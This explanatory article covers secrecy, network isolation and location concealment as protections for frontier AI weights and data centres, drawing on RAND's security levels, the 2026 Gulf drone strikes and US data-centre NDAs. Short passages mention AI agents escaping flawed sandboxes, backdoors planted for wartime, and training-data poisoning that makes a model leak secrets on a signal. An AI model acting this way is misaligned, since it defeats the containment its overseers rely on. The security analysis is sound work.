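# Secrecy of AI facilities and physical isolation as security measures for powerful AI systems

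## What secrecy and isolation are meant to protect

Secrecy and physical isolation are security measures for AI systems whose theft, destruction or misbehaviour could do harm well beyond the company that built them. A developer can hide where its computers are, cut them off from outside networks, and limit what staff, partners and the public know about the work. Armies and intelligence services have long done all of this, but AI developers began more recently. Much of the vocabulary used for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The report describes who might steal an AI model, how they might do it, and what it would take to stop them.

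### The model, its weights and the know-how behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, or similar models that also handle images and sound. Each is a very large mathematical function whose architecture determines which operations happen and in what order. Its abilities are encoded in its weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model's outputs fit an enormous body of text and other data.

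Training takes place in a data centre, one or more buildings full of specialised processors (GPUs) with the power and cooling they need. RAND estimated that training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, where a GPU-year is the work one GPU does in a year. To finish within months, a developer has to run many thousands of GPUs on the same job at once, so frontier training needs a large site.

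Training an AI model produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. The thief still needs processors to run it and must know its architecture, though RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. These are small obstacles compared with training the model from scratch. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a US cent to run a finished model for a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND report's first author, estimates that stealing a model saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are included.

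A stolen copy also runs without the developer's safeguards. A developer can monitor use and block dangerous requests on its own servers, but not on someone else's machines, and it cannot recall the copy. According to RAND, by 2024 developers had already lost control of copies of one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. Commercial use makes the weights harder to protect, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Isolating the training site does not protect copies in the other four settings.

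The know-how used to produce the weights is a separate asset and is harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better architecture, a better way of selecting training data, and a trick that makes the finished model cheaper to run. The paper reports that, for language models tested between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months.

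A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but gets only one model, which will become outdated. A thief who steals a technique can use it in every model they train afterwards. The technique is of little use to someone without the processors, data and engineers to apply it, although they could sell it to someone better equipped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. A rival that obtained the method before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it built afterwards.

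Insights also lack the protection that comes with large size. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and the most valuable ones may be small. Experts at the RAND team's workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, which limits on network traffic would not prevent.

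### Three threats and three measures

More has been written about theft than about any other threat, and RAND's 2024 report covers only theft. It sorts 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights, into nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking that exploits unpatched software, stolen passwords, or a misconfigured server. Others need no hacking, such as bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, or tampering with equipment before a supplier delivers it. The most extreme are armed break-in and military takeover.

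Physical attack and sabotage aim to damage, destroy or secretly alter the system, so the attacker has no need to carry terabytes of data out of the building. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a US government programme, lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft. His example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor (a hidden means of access or control) in a company's AI system and leaves it there for wartime. The backdoor would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to pay for the defence. An attacker using a missile or a bomb has to know which building to hit.

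The remaining threat comes from the model itself, so isolation also has to keep the model from getting out. An AI agent is a model that runs commands, writes and executes code, and uses other software with little supervision. Developers train and test agents inside a sandbox, a software-enforced environment that limits what a program can reach. If the sandbox is flawed or badly configured, an agent may get into systems it was not meant to reach, as agents from more than one developer did in 2026.

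These threats can combine when a model's access becomes a route for theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an internal coding assistant with wide access to a company's files may show employees material they aren't cleared to see. An outside attacker might also plant examples in the training data so that a model later collects secrets, or sends them out, when given a signal.

A developer can take three kinds of measures against these threats. Location secrecy means concealing where a facility is, what it does or who uses it, even if the building itself is in plain view. Network isolation means preventing computers from exchanging data with outside networks, by software or by physical separation. Its strictest form is the air gap, in which no cable or radio link joins the protected network to any other. Organisational secrecy means limiting what staff, partners and the public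 know. Inside a company, this is usually done through compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their task requires.

| Measure | Theft | Physical attack or sabotage | Model acting outside its environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location secrecy | Hinders break-ins and spying on site; little help against remote hacking | Strong while the secret lasts | None |
| Network isolation | Closes most remote routes; leaves insiders, suppliers and intruders | Stops sabotage over a network; useless against explosives | Strong: removes the way out |
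| Organisational secrecy | Strong for algorithmic insights; fewer people to bribe or deceive | Conceals layouts and weak points | Slight |

The gradings are based on how each measure works, and real cases are less clear-cut. An air gap, for instance, does not rule out remote theft, since RAND includes "digital access to air-gapped networks" among its 38 attack vectors. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack gives no protection against the others. A bribed administrator can still compromise a perfectly isolated network, and keeping a building secret does not protect its computers if anyone can reach them over the internet.

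### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The level of protection needed depends on who is attacking. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attacks at the operational capacity with the same number.

| Capacity | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
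|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person of limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
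| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

OC5 operations have a thousand times the budget of OC3 operations, but they differ in more than money. An OC5 operation involves roughly a thousand specialists working for years against one target, at up to a million dollars per person. For comparison, RAND puts the US Defense Department's 2020 budget for cyber operations at at least $3.7 billion. Some of the specialists are hackers, while others recruit informants or get into buildings, and their expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can intercept communications, use access and infrastructure their state has built up over decades, and rely on legal cover. Even the strongest states mount only a handful of OC5 operations, whereas they can run more than a hundred OC4 operations in a year.

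RAND built the scale largely on expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and had experts score how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then placed the defence against each vector at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. The experts rated eight of the 38 vectors as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company that considers only criminals could leave all eight open.

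The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions reflect this disagreement, since a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. SL5 is best read as a design target, which the later SL5 Standard is meant to turn into detailed requirements. A company that announces SL5 has not shown that an attack by an intelligence service would fail.

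RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. According to Nevo's later proposal, no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when they are used in production to answer customers. RAND called for more research on how to protect weights in production.

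Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five attacker classes to algorithmic insights and counted 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include former employees, conversations that coax secrets out of staff, and screens read over someone's shoulder. An organisation can aim for a different security level for each asset, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

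### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security specialists tend to distrust secrecy as a defence, and they usually cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist. In 1883, when armies had begun to send orders by telegraph, he published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not need to be kept secret, so that no harm follows if the enemy gets hold of it. Another was that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

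The two requirements work together. A cipher consists of a general method, which many people have to know, and a key, a short secret value that selects one way of applying the method. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering among the ways an enemy can obtain a cipher system. When that happens, an army whose security lies entirely in the key can pick a new key and keep using the same equipment. An army that relied on keeping the method secret has to replace everything, and may not find out in time that it needs to.

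Kerckhoffs's principle rejects secrecy as the sole defence, but it allows designers to keep a system's details secret as long as they assume the enemy knows them. Any secret in a security plan can be tested by supposing that the attacker already knows it and checking whether the remaining defences hold. If they do, the secret is an extra obstacle for the attacker, but if they fail, the plan was relying on the attacker not learning it. RAND's benchmark uses secrecy consistently with this principle. At SL4, it calls for the developer to treat details of the weight security system as sensitive and to have four independent layers of security (eight at SL5).

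By Kerckhoffs's standard, a data centre's location is a poor secret to depend on. The operator can replace any of the site's keys in Kerckhoffs's sense, such as passwords, encryption keys and access badges, in a day, but it cannot move a site full of processors, power lines and cooling plant because a photograph has appeared.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, asked why a military base hides its booby traps while computer specialists insist that hiding gains nothing. His answer was that hiding works well against a first attack but badly against repeated ones, particularly when attackers talk to each other. If a pit on the path to a house is covered with leaves, the first trespasser falls in, but the second has heard the crash or read about the pit on the internet, and walks around it. Hiding works badly for widely used software because thousands of people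 probe the same product and share what they find. The defender can recover some of the advantage by digging several pits, or by filling in old ones and digging new ones between attacks, so that each attempt is again like the first.

Swire's distinction suggests that hiding a data centre's location is more useful than hiding the design of its software. Much of the software is in use elsewhere, where attackers can study it at leisure, so hiding its design achieves little. An air strike or an armed raid may come only once, and an attacker who has to search for the target first may give up or strike the wrong place. But the site is like a hidden pit that its owner cannot move once it has been found. Swire also distinguishes pits, which are revealed when they work, from hidden cameras, which an intruder may never notice. On this reasoning, secrecy about how a site watches for intruders should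 last longer than secrecy about where the site is.

Swire later compared two clichés, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships", and concluded that both are often wrong. He also saw a reason to expect too much secrecy: government agencies, which face no market competition, and companies with monopoly power both gain from hiding more than is good for everyone else. RAND's position on AI facilities is closer to the programmers' view. Its overview of the measures for the five security levels includes guards, inspections and, at the highest level, a completely isolated network, but it doesn't include concealing the site.

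## Why developers and states would hide where AI is built

The main reason to hide a data centre is to protect it from sabotage and armed attack, since a thief may never need to go there. Armed attack is no longer hypothetical, as Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on 1 March 2026.

### From an address to an attack

When an attacker chooses a target, what a site does matters as much as where it is. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council have about 115 data centres, according to figures from the research firm Arizton in Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting. An attacker who wants to set back AI development has to know which of these data centres train or run important models, and a developer that hides this makes the search longer.

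Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have modelled what such an attacker would look for, as Help Net Security reports in *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. In the model, a country's AI capability depends on specialised processors, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Two rival countries each try to build up their own supply and degrade the other's, by force or by indirect means such as hacking, economic pressure and propaganda.

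One study traces national computing power down to the individual server cabinet. A standard cabinet holds 32 processors, which together perform about 128 million billion calculations a second (128 petaFLOPS). The study also estimates the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier data centres in the United States and China. Project Rainier, the Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws some 751 megawatts. At 32 processors to a cabinet, that is roughly 14,700 cabinets at a single address. Anyone with the address and a few such estimates can work out how much of a rival's capacity one attack might remove.

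The model maps relationships without simulating them numerically, and some of its values are assumptions, such as the number of frontier models needed to reach a new generation of capability, which is set at five. The researchers left sabotage through training data or the chip supply chain for later work. The model is useful as a list of what an enemy might attack, but it does not estimate how likely an attack is to succeed or how much hiding a site would reduce the odds.

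Attackers who know a facility's address can watch it to learn when shifts change, which contractors come and go, and where the transformers stand. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) describe touring a data centre with former special forces soldiers, who asked which companies had made the fire alarms and put up the building. Answers to such questions tell an attacker which people and suppliers to approach. Concealing the site prevents this surveillance until someone finds it. After that, the owner can still hide the interior, but not the yard outside.

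An attacker's next step is to get someone inside, by recruiting a guard or technician or by posing as a contractor. Knowing the address narrows the search for recruits and contractors to local firms and the nearest towns. Keeping the location secret helps only modestly, because builders, electricians and guards all have to know where they work. It does not help at all if a foreign service recruits a researcher at the company's headquarters who can reach the weights over the internal network.

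Concealing where equipment is going also makes it harder to sabotage a particular site. If a supplier knows which transformer is going to which site, someone at the supplier can tamper with that one unit. But secrecy does not stop an attacker who controls the factory from tampering with every unit. Harris and Harris give the example of baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power even when the server is off. They say one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's supply, so sabotaged controllers would end up in hidden and well-known data centres alike. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the parts.

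Attackers can also target the equipment that keeps the computers running. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline. An attacker using a rifle or a drone has to know the site and preferably its layout, while one who hacks the cooling controls needs a network connection and may not care which country the building is in.

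Location secrecy is most useful against a direct strike, because most commercial sites have little other protection from one. Amazon's data centres have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but these are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026).

### Gladstone AI's claim about cheap attacks

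Harris and Harris say that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months.

The claim combines two people's estimates. In November 2024 the Gladstone team visited a data centre that housed AI clusters for one of the largest cloud companies. A former special forces operator estimated that a strike on a key component could cost under $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. When the team then asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least."

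Outsiders can check very little of this. The published version names neither man and blacks out the weapon, the component and the details of the site. Harris and Harris say their sources asked for the redactions because the attack would be so easy to copy. The request is reasonable, but it means readers have to trust Harris and Harris, who were arguing for much heavier government involvement in AI security. Nobody tried the attack, even on a spare component. The report as a whole draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, but the figure of $20,000 to $30,000 rests on a handful of conversations about one or two kinds of equipment.

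Parts of the claim are still plausible. Harris and Harris say that many critical components are on back-order for several years, which would explain the long repair time, and Brookings independently names power and cooling equipment as weak points. The Gulf strikes also showed that drones can close a data centre for more than six months, though not that a $20,000 attack could do it. Harris and Harris add that simple, cheap add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack. If so, the operator should fit them even if the site's location is secret.

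### The Gulf strikes of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel bombed military and government targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. Early on 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain without hitting it. Help Net Security attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a downed drone, but AWS referred to a strike close by in its notice, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026).

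AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. It divides each cloud region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not affect them all. In the UAE the drones hit two of the three zones. The third kept working, though some of its services were indirectly affected (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). The outage disrupted about a dozen core services, and the affected customers included banks or other financial institutions, according to an anonymous source quoted in SunStar's *Amazon cloud hubs in UAE damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Customers elsewhere noticed little. AP contrasted the strikes with earlier AWS software faults, which had disrupted services around the world.

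The damage in the Gulf was lasting. A second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged in April. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS announced in mid-September that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones or only in its Bahrain region. AWS said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its services were designed to withstand, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, and promised customers there more news in early 2027.

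Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed the strikes and said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the US military. In late March the Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Iran threatened firms including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and G42, the UAE's leading AI company.

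In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named a site built specifically for AI as a potential target. The site, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It will draw one gigawatt and is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The video included a map of its supposed location, and the caption read, "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Iran did not carry out the threat, and by late October G42's data centre division still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts before the end of the year.

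A ceasefire in June soon broke down, and Iran kept making threats. In an interview CNN published on 29 November, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran would strike American-linked data centres in the region if the United States resumed the war, and that this would cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He named no sites. About six analysts whom CNN consulted thought that large, sustained attacks could seriously harm the Gulf economies but would not bring down the American one.

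EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, but insurance had become much more expensive and the boards of several developers had grown cautious about new commitments.

### Whether secrecy could have protected the Gulf sites

Amazon already kept the locations of its data centres partly secret. It does not usually disclose how many it has, and it tells the public only which regions they serve. This did not prevent two direct hits. Cloud customers want their data centre nearby, and the zones of an AWS region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, so anyone who knows the region has a small area to search. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres in general are "on Google Maps".

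Hiding who used the sites might have helped more. If the Guards really chose the Bahrain site for its military customers, concealing those customers could have made it a less attractive target. But the Guards gave this reason after the strike, and it may have been a justification for hitting whatever they could reach. Secrecy also would not have protected the Bahrain building from a drone that came down next door.

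Stargate UAE is the better test because its exact location was supposed to be secret. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* describes the site as near Al Dhafra Air Base and not publicly known, and two people familiar with the project confirmed the location. So Iran, or someone helping it, had found the site less than a year after President Trump announced the campus in May 2025. Reuters does not explain how. The air base hosts American troops and Iran attacked it during the war, so the campus would have been near a target even if its location had stayed secret.

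The Gulf case is therefore weak evidence that secrecy can protect a site from a state. It doesn't show that secrecy is useless, since nobody knows whether Iran would have struck Stargate in March if it had found the site earlier. It is also little help in judging how secrecy would work for a site that its owners tried to hide from the start, with no public announcement or famous partners.

### Building abroad

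The owners could instead put the most important sites out of range. Brookings, a US think tank, published its analysis in August 2026 as the first paper of a nine-month project, with funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. It is a scoping paper, so it describes the risks without ranking them or estimating how likely they are.

Brookings lists several dangers of building frontier data centres in other countries. Spies or insiders could steal model weights or alter the systems. The host government could use its laws to force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. A country hosting a large share of American AI computing could use this as leverage in a dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive. The United States also cannot guarantee the physical safety of a building in a war zone, whatever it has agreed with the host.

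Building abroad also makes secrecy harder to keep. A host state that supplies the land, electricity and air defence has to know where the site is, and five gigawatts is far too much power to obtain without its knowledge. The owner then depends on that state's officials to keep the location secret.

Answering users' requests works better close to the users, but training depends much less on location, as Brookings points out. A developer could therefore keep its training sites at home and build abroad only to serve customers there. But it may struggle to build enough capacity at home. In parts of the United States, getting permits and a grid connection can take years, and many people do not want a data centre nearby. In the elections of November 2026, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballots on data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike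 US Data Centres* (2026). After Rezaei's interview, some Americans posted details of data centres in their own towns and suggested, mostly as a joke, that Iran hit those instead. A developer that wants a secret site at home would have to hide it from local residents who might oppose it and reveal its location.

### The case for defending a site in the open

An owner who follows Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the enemy knows the address. Critics of concealment can therefore argue that the money should go toward surviving an attack. The UAE has moved toward this approach. According to Reuters, its officials are likely to break up the five-gigawatt campus into a network of smaller sites across the country. They are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and extra power and cooling. They may put the most sensitive facilities,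 such as those that hold military data, inside mountains. There are also cheaper options, such as nets to catch drones.

Defenses such as jammers still work after an enemy has found the site. A jammer that stops half the drones today will probably stop some tomorrow. But location secrecy can fail all at once, and the owner may not notice. Iran wanted to frighten investors, so it announced that it had found Stargate, but an enemy planning a surprise attack would have kept quiet.

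But open defences also have limits. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably stop long campaigns by swarms of cheap drones, or protect the power supply outside the fence. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains that spreading out is expensive because every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Spreading out can also slow training, which works best when the processors are close together.

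Spare capacity helped less in the Gulf than its designers intended. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that Amazon can generally lose one data centre without much trouble, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for the work. An enemy can choose to hit two distant buildings on the same night, which rarely happens in the accidents engineers usually plan for.

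Backups worked for the AWS customers who had them. AWS advised customers to recover from copies in other regions, and the data it later gave up on existed nowhere else. A developer can protect its weights in the same way, since a few terabytes are easy to store in a second place, although each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Duplicating a data centre is harder. According to the Maryland and Sandia researchers, any rack of AI processors that draws more than 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and older data centres must be rebuilt to house such equipment. A developer that loses its main training site could keep its finished models and still be unable to train the next one for months.

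The argument that concealment costs little and gains time holds for leaving a site off public maps, withholding the names of its users and keeping its floor plans confidential, which are all cheap. Hiding the building itself is expensive, and Brookings calls data centres "costly to conceal".

The time gained through secrecy can be valuable, because a site is most exposed before its defences are ready. In November, Rezaei threatened data centres still under construction, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. An owner that keeps a location secret for even a year can use that year to install jammers, bury cables and stock spare transformers. The UAE began its review only after the missile attacks had started, and it is now adding protection to Stargate's first phase during construction. Before the review, the project's owners had not used any time gained through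 secrecy to prepare for an air attack.

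## Whether a large AI data centre can be kept secret

An owner who hopes to gain a year through secrecy must first hide a construction site, then a building that may use as much electricity as a small city. American developers already hide projects for months, though mostly from neighbours and competitors. A foreign intelligence service is harder to hide from, because it can buy satellite images, read power companies' filings and recruit people who work on the site.

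### How developers conceal sites now

Companies usually keep such projects secret with non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which people promise not to pass on what they learn. In March 2025 three men offered Timothy Grosser, a doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250-acre farm, 35 times what he had paid in 1988. One of them said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not give its name or his own. He offered to share limited details of the project if Grosser signed an NDA, but Grosser refused (Kainz, 2025, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*). Five months later, local officials told a public meeting that a developer was considering the county for a data centre.

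Kainz was writing for NBC News, which reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. These companies exist mainly to hold property or sign papers for someone else. According to Quartz, people can form one in Delaware or Nevada without disclosing its owners or directors. Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures, two Delaware companies run by the same man, fronted for Google projects in Arkansas. Willowbend applied for the permits, and Google's name did not appear in the public filings.

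NDAs are common well beyond that sample. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, led a study that found them in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres, and he thinks the real number is higher. Spotlight PA (2026) used public records requests to find at least eight NDAs that township, county and state officials in Pennsylvania had signed. According to Type Investigations (2026), Meta required everyone to sign its NDA before joining the negotiations over its Hyperion site in Louisiana.

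Developers also use code names, such as "Project Cumulus" for a 440-acre proposal in Saint Charles, Missouri, and "Project Blue" for a $3.6 billion Amazon proposal near Tucson, Arizona. In Farmington, Minnesota, residents didn't learn that a project was a data centre until six months into planning, according to a local environmental group. Even when a data centre is publicly known, outsiders often can't tell which AI company uses it, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Oracle, Amazon and others.

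On 22 January 2026, Applied Digital, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that now builds data centres for AI, announced that it had broken ground on a 430-megawatt (MW) campus called Delta Forge 1, giving its location only as the southern United States. Its chief executive, Wes Cummins, told the technology site The Register that he wanted to protect a small town that wasn't ready for national media attention. "We're not trying to hide anything," he said, according to Tom's Hardware. The Register also reported that the company had met local opposition to earlier projects, according to Data Center International's *Applied Digital breaks ground on 430 MW ‘Delta Forge 1’ AI campus*.

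The site's location became public within about seven months, before the campus was due to start operating in mid-2027. Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus* named the site as Rapides Parish. By late August, residents had confronted local officials at a town hall meeting, and one of the officials confirmed that Applied Digital had required them to sign NDAs (NPR's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026)).

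### The reasons for this secrecy and the objections to it

Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, gave Type Investigations several reasons for the agreements. A publicly traded company may be unable to tell its shareholders about a project before the formal announcement. A company comparing states does not want Louisiana to know what Mississippi is offering, and it may not want competitors to know where it is looking. The director of Mason County's industrial development authority was more worried about the neighbours. He said that if he told people what he knew, they would put it on Facebook and the company might leave.

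None of these reasons involves espionage, and the methods reflect that. An NDA relies on the threat of a lawsuit, which deters a county official but not a foreign intelligence service. It also creates a record of who knows something. In Mason County, 18 of the 20 landowners who received offers signed purchase contracts. The company did not tell them its name, which is a better precaution than asking them to keep quiet.

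Critics object that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) about data centres prevent elected officials from answering to voters. Five officials told NBC News that NDAs barred them from sharing information with their constituents. Pat Garofalo of the non-profit American Economic Liberties Project called this a violation of "a very fundamental norm of democracy". In Arizona, an NDA covered Pima County officials, but the city of Tucson would have had to supply the data centre's water and power. Tucson's leaders said they learned the details only late in the process.

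The industry replies that NDAs keep competitors from learning a company's plans before it announces them, and that they are common in other development. Mason County's attorney, John Estill, said signing was the only way for officials to stay informed. These arguments are reasonable while a company is still choosing between sites, but they are much weaker once a council has to vote on water, power and zoning. Pima County's NDAs now lapse 90 days before any vote by a county body.

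Secrecy also caused some of the opposition it was meant to avoid. The backers of Project Cumulus withdrew after thousands of residents protested, and in August 2025 Saint Charles became the first American city to ban data centre construction for a year. Tucson's council rejected Project Blue.

Some governments have since restricted these agreements. On 18 August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order barring state agencies under his authority from entering NDAs with data centre developers (Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*). The order doesn't cover townships or counties. Legislators in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois have introduced bills on NDAs, and Big Rapids Township in Michigan has banned them in matters of public interest, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in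 Data Center Development Deals*. Microsoft announced in 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Where such rules apply, a developer with a real security reason for hiding a site can't rely on an ordinary commercial agreement and would probably need the government's help.

### What gives a site away

Power companies plan years ahead, so their filings can reveal the size of a data centre project even when the developer's name is secret. While Mason County's officials, under NDAs, were refusing to name the developer, a filing from the East Kentucky Power Cooperative showed that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031.

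Permits are often as informative. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails, and because these pollute the air, American developers normally need an air quality permit. The application may include blueprints, the address, the owner, and the number and size of the generators. The non-profit research institute Epoch AI searches local permit databases for these documents to help map AI data centres.

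An observer looking from above can distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming high-voltage power. An owner can put a roof over the substation, but the power cables still have to reach it.

Investigators could also look for a hidden data centre by tracing AI chips, which depend on a few suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips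 untraced, which is their rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Information can also leak through other suppliers and workers. A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that the suppliers' public statements or private records may reveal a hidden one. It also mentions social media posts about construction work. Delta Forge 1 alone was expected to need more than 1,000 construction workers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks, as a highly feasible way to look for secret data centres.

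Much of this research comes from people who want states to be able to check that rivals are complying with an AI treaty. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) is an early example. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight such proposals, it covers satellite images, aerial images, power monitoring and whistleblower protection. A hostile state can refuse to let aircraft in or to share its electricity records, but satellites do not need permission, so they matter most when the owner is uncooperative.

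Satellite images reveal less about smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match its computing capacity.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
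| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts rest on a 2023 study of the data centre industry and are probably too low. The 10 MW limit for satellite detection has weaker support. It comes from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. The limit is physically plausible, since cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. But the test provides little evidence about deliberate concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that concealment could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

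### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

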